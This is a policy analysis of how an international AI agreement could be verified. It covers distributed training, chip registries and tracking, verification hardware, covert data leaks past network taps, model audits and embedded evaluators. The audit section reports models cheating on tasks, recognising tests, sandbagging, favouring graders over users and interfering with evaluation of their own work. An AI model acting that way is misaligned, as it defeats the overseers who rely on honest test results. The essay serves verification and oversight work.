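A limit on training is easier to police when a large run needs a single enormous cluster. But developers can now divide a run among distant sites that train separately and periodically exchange updates. Google DeepMind (2026) has built a system that does this at internet-scale bandwidth and can mix different generations of chips. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes distributed pretraining of a model with a hundred billion parameters, although parameters measure a model's size, not the compute used to train it.

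Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch thinks this is unlikely before 2030, because the small companies and volunteers involved would struggle to gather enough chips.

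A government would have much less trouble finding chips, and it could break an agreement by exceeding the limit, even if it remained behind the frontier. In Rahman's model, a well-funded evader could use distributed training to cross every existing or proposed compute threshold, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The exact costs are uncertain because the largest published distributed run used about a hundredth of the compute that Rahman expects to be feasible.

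Splitting a training run also makes its computing power harder to count, since each piece can look like an ordinary small job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that cloud companies would struggle to spot a run divided among them unless they shared information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that frontier runs could become harder to detect by physical signs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

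Rahman's main countermeasures are a chip registry, limits on the memory as well as the computing power of unregistered clusters, and whistleblower programs. The registry is especially useful because distributed training is inefficient, which means an evader needs more chips in total and has more to hide.

### Capability that a pretraining cap misses

Developers used to improve their models mostly by making pretraining bigger. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift toward taking a pretrained model and adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage and used a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company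 Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining its base model.

Negotiators could deal with this by capping all training compute, whatever the method. They would then depend more on the accounting for reinforcement learning, which works worst because reinforcement learning has lower utilization and is harder to re-run reliably.

The compute used to run a model is a harder problem. A model can attempt a question many times or reason about it for longer, and *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the recent progress to this extra work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers training but not use, as did the American reporting threshold before its repeal. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴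 if the model used more compute on each answer. Compute accounting would record all that work, but capability could still rise without any discrepancy in the accounts, because the agreement would allow the extra work.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* questions how much of a burden this extra work will remain, since the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. That decline makes a verifier's job harder, because the same chips can do more each year. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anyone who tracked only computing capacity would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of about 1.8.

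Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that is dangerous only when run with a great deal of compute may have to run on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But a frontier model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so counting the chips in big data centers won't contain a model that is dangerous in ordinary use.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

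If a fixed limit loses force over time, the parties could agree to lower it every year. At the ten-times rate, they would cut it tenfold annually, but they would probably get the rate wrong. If the true rate were 50 times a year, the limit would be 25 times too loose after two years. If it were two times a year, the limit would be 25 times too strict. Regular reviews could correct some of that error if both governments accepted the new estimates.

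Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. On the 20,000 chips in the example, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 16 percent of all the computing the chips did in 90 days. A hidden run of 10²³ FLOP would be 0.16 percent, which a verifier couldn't detect if their estimate of utilization may be off by a tenth. Lowering the limit keeps the rule aimed at the right capability, but the accounting isn't precise enough to enforce it.

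It also brings in many more developers. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, even if the threshold doesn't change. Barnett adds that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and that the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. States could keep compute counts useful for longer by restricting research into more efficient AI, but then they would have to verify that neither side had a secret research program.

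Politics may also push the other way. The EU can change its own threshold without negotiating with a rival. Yet Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, despite calls from experts and governments. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had wanted to raise the threshold to spare local companies. The comparison with a treaty is loose, because the EU rule triggers extra duties rather than a ban. Still, a treaty that needed to cut its threshold tenfold every year would be safer with the cuts written in at signing.

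### Large clusters and scarce chips

Defenders of compute limits can reply, largely correctly, that record-size training runs still need enormous, conspicuous facilities. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that developers could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but will probably build multi-gigawatt data centers first. Even the dozen sites would be huge. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of noticing an attempt to go far beyond today's frontier. They are much less likely to notice someone matching today's frontier models two years from now with a hundredth of the compute. A limit meant to prevent a specific danger has to stop those smaller runs too.

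TSMC's dominance of chip manufacturing is a stronger reason for optimism. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. States could record each new chip at the factory and track it from there. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so production should stay concentrated beyond the first years of an agreement.

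Chips already sold are harder to trace. Some have passed through smugglers, and others may sit in military data centers that no government wants to open to inspectors. The problem would ease a little over time. If states registered every new chip from the day of signing, and computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would make up only about 15 percent of total capacity after two years.

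But the number of chips a cheater needs doesn't depend on how many exist in the world. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days would take about 3,200 of the chips in the example. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. A search that found 99 percent of them would miss about 157,000, nearly fifty times as many as the hidden run would need.

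## Verification hardware and how long it will take

Chip counts and electricity readings show how much computing a country could have done, but not what it was for. Verification hardware could help by recording or limiting what the chips do. Engineers are working on three kinds: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. No government could rely on any of them today to check a rival. Developing hardware that governments can rely on will probably take years, most of them after someone has built a working prototype.

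### Security features inside the chips

Security features built into a chip can help verify what it runs. Under *secure boot*, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. Under *confidential computing*, it runs a job in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, and issues a signed statement of which code is running there. A verifier who could trust these signatures would learn that a particular chip ran the declared program on the declared model. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method.

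Some of these features are already common because they protect ordinary customers from hackers. Nvidia's AI chips, for example, support confidential computing. But a government that wants to break an agreement physically controls the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. If it extracts the secret key behind the signatures, it can forge them. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

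*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tougher chip with many redundant "security blocks". The blocks check that the chip has a genuine license to operate, and use random numbers to stop anyone from replaying an old license. They use standard circuit components, so existing factories could make them. But they would have to go into the next generation of chips, since nobody can add circuits to a finished chip.

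The longer it takes to ship AI chips with security features, the more chips will be in use without them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be nearly seven times as large in two years. If a security feature first shipped then, a state could go on using the older chips for years.

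A rival also has to trust whoever made the chip. China might reasonably suspect an American designer of leaving a back door, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to check that a chip's design and manufacture are free of tampering, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. One obvious check would be to scan the finished chip and compare it with the design files, but Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem.

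### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose putting taps between the AI chips to read the traffic of a training run as it happens. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centers, but the strongest need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Nobody yet knows how to show from this traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that splitting the light in an optical cable may weaken the signal enough that it needs amplifying, and that manufacturers may struggle to make enough taps that can handle so much data.

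The border of the data center is an easier place to start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that covers every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device first overwrites the technical fields that could carry a hidden message in each packet of data. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to signal through timing.

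The device also computes a *hash* of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the inspected state keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the state must submit the matching data to a secure facility that re-runs the work. As in the sampling described earlier, a modest number of checks can be effective. If one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

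The two governments don't have to trust any one processor. When the device needs random numbers to overwrite a field, each side commits to a number of its own, *a* or *b*, before either reveals it. The device then combines them bit by bit:

$$r = a \oplus b$$

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. As long as one side chose at random, the result is random, so the other side can't use it to send a message. Passive optical splitters, which contain no software, let both sides watch the same light and check each other's equipment. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach because a hostile supplier could alter a chip in ways that nobody can repair after installation.

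The largest leak they found is in the AI's own answers. The same model can give slightly different results because of the way chips round numbers, so a verifier who re-runs the work has to tolerate small differences. A cheater could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak is

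$$0.1 \times 2{,}000 \times 200{,}000 = 4 \times 10^{7} \text{ bits per second}$$

At that rate, a cheater could get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the cheater controls every answer. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released code that makes a large commercial model's output exactly repeatable, which may stop this leak. If it does, a cheater could still send messages by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day, so sending a terabyte would take about 22 million years.

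Small secrets are much harder to contain. A 2,000-character description of a better training method is about 16,000 bits, so even the fake failures could leak it in 16 days. The device is therefore good at stopping a state from secretly training a model and moving it elsewhere, but much weaker against a state that keeps the model inside the cluster and uses it for research. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that catching secret work inside the cluster would take other measures, such as internal taps.

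The verification device exists as a design and a software simulation, but not yet as hardware. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed it to fit existing clusters of 100,000 chips or more. It would still need guards and inspectors, because a hidden radio transmitter or signals sent through the power lines could bypass it completely. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats physical security as a prerequisite for the same reason, although its inspectors would check the wiring and wouldn't have to examine the silicon.

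The early versions would also cover only part of the problem. A comment on the forum version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests verifying everyday use of models first and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. However, many proposed limits apply to training.

### Power meters and slow connections

Power meter readings help inspectors check declared jobs and estimate total compute, though inspectors can't tell from them what a chip is calculating. Meters are also easy to add to old data centers and work without access to a company's secrets.

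The hard part is interpreting the readings. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could tell what a chip is doing from its power use if a state were trying to disguise the work. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could record readings from known jobs and compare later readings with them. Engineers would also need tamper-proof enclosures for the servers and the trusted cluster for re-running samples. The two governments don't yet have that cluster.

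Scher and Thiergart describe another option, which limits communication between chips instead of monitoring what they do. Inspectors would divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still send text to users, but it couldn't efficiently exchange the large updates that a shared training run needs. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code.

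The connections would have to be slow enough to prevent training with the newer methods that already work over the internet. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Under the assumptions of the earlier compute example, one group of 128 chips could do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP at signing would be within a single group's reach about 17 months later.

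### Chip location and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to use than any of these designs because the US government wants them for another purpose, stopping smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believes computers containing its chips are being smuggled.

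The usual method is the signal timing described earlier. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometers of it. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but it can't show which building the chip is in.

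CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* finds that a chip-tracking system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads, but also has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. The paper recommends letting companies try different methods before the government requires any particular one.

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that customers use to show US auditors where their AI chips are. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. It also works through the customer, which under an AI agreement could be the government suspected of violating it.

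The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on where advanced chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

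In November, senators were considering three chip security bills, including this one, for the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, then backed a package of stronger limits on chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His support makes some chip measures more likely to pass, but a sales limit doesn't require a chip to report its location.

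*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt. Engineers would get practice with real chips and smugglers. The tests would do little to reassure Beijing, because the bill is meant to keep American chips out of China and gives China no view of American data centers.

### From a prototype to something a rival will rely on

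The border tap could probably be ready before the other designs, since it fits existing data centers and its builders expect a demonstration to take only months. In the table's rough schedule, only the prototype row is based on a published estimate, and the other rows are guesses.

| Step | Rough time | Would more money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype | 3–6 months | Yes |
| Pilot in a working data center | 6–12 months | A little, once an operator agrees |
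| Hostile testing and redesign | 6–12 months | Partly, but each redesign needs new tests |
| Manufacture in quantity | 6–12 months | Yes, within the limits of suppliers |
| Installation and inspection | 6–18 months | Yes, if governments let inspectors in |

These steps take between 27 months and five years if done one after another. Some could overlap, for example if factories prepared during the pilot. But a serious flaw discovered after manufacture could force the engineers to start over.

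Hostile testing, in which skilled people try to defeat the device, is probably the hardest step to rush. A large budget can pay for more attackers, but it can't guarantee that they will find the trick a foreign intelligence service will think of. The testers also need a finished device to attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports grades from amodo, which tracks the field's progress, for the work on checking AI jobs by re-running them. The algorithms have advanced considerably, but physical security, the security of the re-running servers and the assurance that taps are properly installed are all "not on track", and hostile testing of the method hasn't started.

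Acceptance has no row in the table because nobody can schedule it. A Chinese security agency might spend a year examining an American device and still reject it. The best way to save time is to reduce the amount of trust needed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which both sides have to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect. Everything else relies on repeated calculations and cross-checks. Each government could then bring equipment it built itself, which is much easier than persuading it to accept its rival's.

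On-chip features would take longer. Their designers would have to get them into a leading company's next chip, wait for it to be manufactured, and then wait for data centers to replace their old chips.

### How the published estimates compare

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most hopeful estimate. It estimates that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The plan needs special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a separate, mutually verified data center for confidential checks. The report assumes that training can spread efficiently over many sites and that algorithms may improve fast, both of which make verification harder.

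According to a table in the same report, states could not verify rules on data-center computing immediately but could do so after five years of serious effort.

Baker and colleagues seem more pessimistic, since they expect that people could circumvent such hardware until much more research is done. But they also outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though physical access to data centers could often substitute for missing technology.

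The three reports agree more than they seem to. All of them find that the hardware isn't ready and that research could make it so. Harack and colleagues put more weight on what a determined effort could achieve, while Baker and colleagues emphasize how much work remains. The findings aren't fully independent, since Miles Brundage worked on both the Harack and Baker reports and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford one. The research could also fail, and the most pessimistic experts the UN board consulted think hardware checks are impossible.

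In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of a *FlexHEG* in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A FlexHEG is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that may destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Seventeen months later, in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development, along with on-chip meters and proof of how a developer trained a model.

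The estimate of how long the engineering would take may have been right, but governments never began a serious program. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate also counts from the start of a serious effort. A government that counts the five years from the report's publication in 2025 and expects the hardware by 2030 will probably be disappointed.

If the hardware can't show that a group of chips is being used within the rules, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Verification hardware would instead allow permitted work to continue, and governments are more likely to sign an agreement that lets them keep using their data centers.

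### Money, people and joint research

Verification hardware would cost little by the standards of the AI industry. The UN board's estimates start at tens of millions of dollars. *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, from the UK government's Council for Science and Technology, puts the cost of designing a leading-edge chip at $50–100 million and of manufacturing it at about $100 million. A new factory costs around $20 billion, so the cost would be far higher if a rival insisted on making every part in its own plant. This is another reason to prefer devices with simple components.

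Funding has nevertheless been a weak point. Baker and colleagues list it as a separate open challenge, and suggest philanthropists, government AI safety institutes and the US military's research agency DARPA as possible sources. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a philanthropic call for proposals, was still seeking a full prototype of a system that locates chips by signal timing, one of the simplest mechanisms in the field.

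The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later. This work is useful but a long way from equipping a country's data centers.

Commercial demand could help pay for verification hardware. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that AI developers could use it to prove that a model passed its safety tests, and cloud companies could use it to prove that nobody had altered a customer's work. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Cankaya says the field urgently needs more specialists in networking, hardware and security, and training them would take more than a few months even with funding.

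Joint research by the United States and China could speed up acceptance of the hardware. If Chinese engineers helped choose the components and attack the prototype, their government would have less to learn about the device afterward. Chinese and Western researchers have already co-written a paper on verification. Building and testing devices together would be more sensitive, especially while the United States is tightening limits on China's access to AI chips.

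Joint work would show a future cheater where the weak points are. But a device that is safe only while its design stays secret isn't much use in an agreement, because the inspected state will have it in its own data centers. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. The two countries could develop the taps together without telling each other which records they will check.

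Governments can start work on verification before they have a treaty. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

### AI as help and as threat

AI could speed up some of this work. *VeriChat* (2026) presents an AI assistant that helps people check chip designs for security flaws. In one case study, a user who knew nothing about an encryption component from an outside supplier found a hidden "Trojan" in it by asking the assistant questions. Three particular bytes in a row triggered the Trojan, which then leaked the secret key through a status light.

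Ordinary testing would rarely set off the three-byte trigger, because the chance is about one in 17 million on each valid cycle. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second would still set it off almost immediately, but with an eight-byte trigger the same test would take nearly 600 years on average. Reading the design is therefore much more promising than trying inputs, and AI can read a great deal of design code. The user in the case study had the design, but a verifier with a finished chip from a rival's factory also has to find out whether the chip matches the design.

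AI could also help engineers prove mathematically that a small device follows its specification, but it can't do much to speed up the slower steps. If it made design and prototyping instant, the schedule in the table would shrink by only about a tenth. If it made hostile testing instant too, 18 to 42 months would remain for pilots, manufacturing and installation.

The same AI skills also help attackers. Scher and Thiergart list new threats from highly capable AI among the core difficulties of verification. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a software security test, is a reason for concern, though it is weaker evidence about physical attacks on hardware. Defenders can use such models to find and fix flaws before a device is installed, but the device may then stay in place for years while the models keep improving. Software updates can repair some flaws, but they can't fix a weakness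 in the silicon.

The inspected state may also have better AI than the inspectors, because its companies can use models they haven't released. It could then find flaws that the inspectors miss, and it would have the most reason to hide them. The hostile testers should therefore have access to the best models on both sides, including unreleased ones, and repeat their tests whenever a much stronger model appears.

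AI probably makes complicated verification hardware less trustworthy over time and simple hardware quicker to check. The border tap has an advantage because its security depends partly on glass splitters that no model can reprogram. Its processors and the servers that re-run the work will still need regular replacement, so the parties would have to agree in advance who can open the boxes and what happens to the monitored chips while a box is open.

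## Model audits and what they can establish today

Verification hardware might one day prove which program a chip ran, but a verifier also needs to know whether the model is dangerous and whether its developer keeps its promises. Model audits are meant to find this out. An auditor may try to determine whether the model being audited is the one the developer uses, what the model can do, and whether the developer follows the safety practices it has announced.

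Auditors can already usefully examine a developer's practices if the developer cooperates. Confirming that the model in use is the one that was tested is easy with an honest developer but, for now, very hard with a hostile state. Finding out what a model can do is the hardest task, because the tests are falling behind the models.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

An honest developer can hash the model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) when the auditor tests the model and again when it goes into service. If the hashes match, so do the weights. But a hash only identifies a file, so a dishonest developer could still submit one model for testing and run a different one.

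MIRI describes running the test inside the sealed area that confidential computing creates on a chip. The chip would confirm that the weights and code being tested are the ones the developer trained or deployed. MIRI expects minimal versions of this soon, though a hostile state might still break the chip's security. The fallback is to re-run recorded answers on a trusted cluster, which the two governments don't have.

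Auditors sometimes want a version of a model that differs from the public one. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. The name suggests a version with fewer safeguards, which would be less likely to refuse a dangerous task and so would better show what a thief or a careless owner could do with the model. The auditor then has to establish that both versions are the same underlying model. Developers also update their models often, and even a little extra training changes a model's hash, so somebody has to decide which updates need a new audit.

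### What a failed test leaves open

A test can show that a model is able to do a task but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time, other tools or another attempt. Tests therefore give a lower bound on ability, while an agreement that bans dangerous capabilities needs an upper bound.

Even a long run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of succeeding at each independent attempt and fails all *n* of them. The largest *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

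$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that fails a task 300 times in an audit could still have a success rate as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, someone who ran it 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. This bound also applies only to the prompts and tools that the auditor tried.

Audits also go out of date, because a developer can later train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer. Anthropic's 17-point gain on Epoch AI's office tasks took less than a month, so a certificate for the older model would quickly have lost its value.

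Tests can no longer measure improvement once models get nearly full marks, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, and harder replacements are expensive. For example, timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. At $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Evaluators can agree on what a model did and still disagree about its score. When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often did things that METR classed as cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, though METR doesn't consider its tests reliable at the higher figure. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24,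 or four and a half doublings, which is 16 months of AI progress at one doubling every 3.5 months. Two governments with opposite interests would probably choose different scoring rules.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that they seem to be in an evaluation, and evaluators can look for such remarks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model made them far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting remarks can't show whether the newer model is worse at spotting tests or has stopped writing down what it notices. Forkast interprets the result the second way.

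Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. Forkast reports that the model tried to game the test but was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring in about 70 percent of the samples. That figure doesn't show how often the model recognized it was being tested, because a model can recognize a test and still misjudge its purpose. The result is mildly reassuring about that one test, since a strategy based on a wrong guess is unlikely to work, but later models may guess better.

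Test recognition can make a model look much safer than it is. Let *m* be the share of ordinary cases in which a model misbehaves, and *r* the share of tests that it recognizes. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, auditors will observe misbehavior at a rate of

$$m_{\text{observed}} = (1 - r)\, m$$

If a model misbehaved in 10 percent of ordinary cases but recognized 90 percent of tests and behaved well in those, auditors would see misbehavior in 1 percent of tests (the 10 and 90 percent figures are hypothetical). To correct for this, they would need to know what share of tests the model recognizes, which is harder to estimate if suspicions of being tested no longer appear in its output.

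Training can also lead models to tailor their behavior to the evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reports that AI agents have even tried to interfere with the evaluation of their own work.

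A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors can partly address this by studying records of ordinary use, where the model is less likely to treat its input as a test. The company holds those records, so an auditor who works only from outside won't see most of them.

### Checking a developer against its own rules

Auditors have made more progress with this question because they can compare documents, data and decisions with what a company has promised. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

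In May 2026, METR published a review of what Anthropic's February report said about AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

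METR agreed with more of the August report. Despite its doubts about the early warning threshold, it accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after that date. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, those of the best models had roughly doubled by then. A review like this can correct the record, but it comes too late to stop a company from training or using a model that breaks the rules.

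The reviews also depend on the developer's good faith. Anthropic chose to share its drafts and data, and METR could not check every statement. A developer that wanted to deceive its reviewer could leave out an unfavorable experiment, and the reviewer might never learn of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could complete a review faster and be harder to mislead. Apollo Research argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for some time, and a misaligned model could already have done harm there. Much of the risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

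In September 2026, as part of a wider plan to slow AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so the company could end the evaluators' access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

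Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

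Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's November assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

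Anthropic's reason is good, particularly for a company that wants AI progress to slow down. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

The access was still useful because METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one, which expressed less confidence that the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers. The public would not have known about the difference if no outsider had read both versions.

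OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. On November 16 the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the arrangement falls short of the promise.

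The terms support that criticism. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves each member of its team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-like access. The team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The same restriction would be a serious flaw in an AI agreement, because a state that broke the rules would probably keep the forbidden model out of public view. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

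Apollo's terms are somewhat better than those of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to investigate whether models tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm.

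### The White House Accord

The United States is already trying, on a small scale, to commit first and check later. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that the companies agreed they would set up: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. All six companies are American, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes, so the Accord covers none of the Chinese developers that an international agreement would have to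 include.

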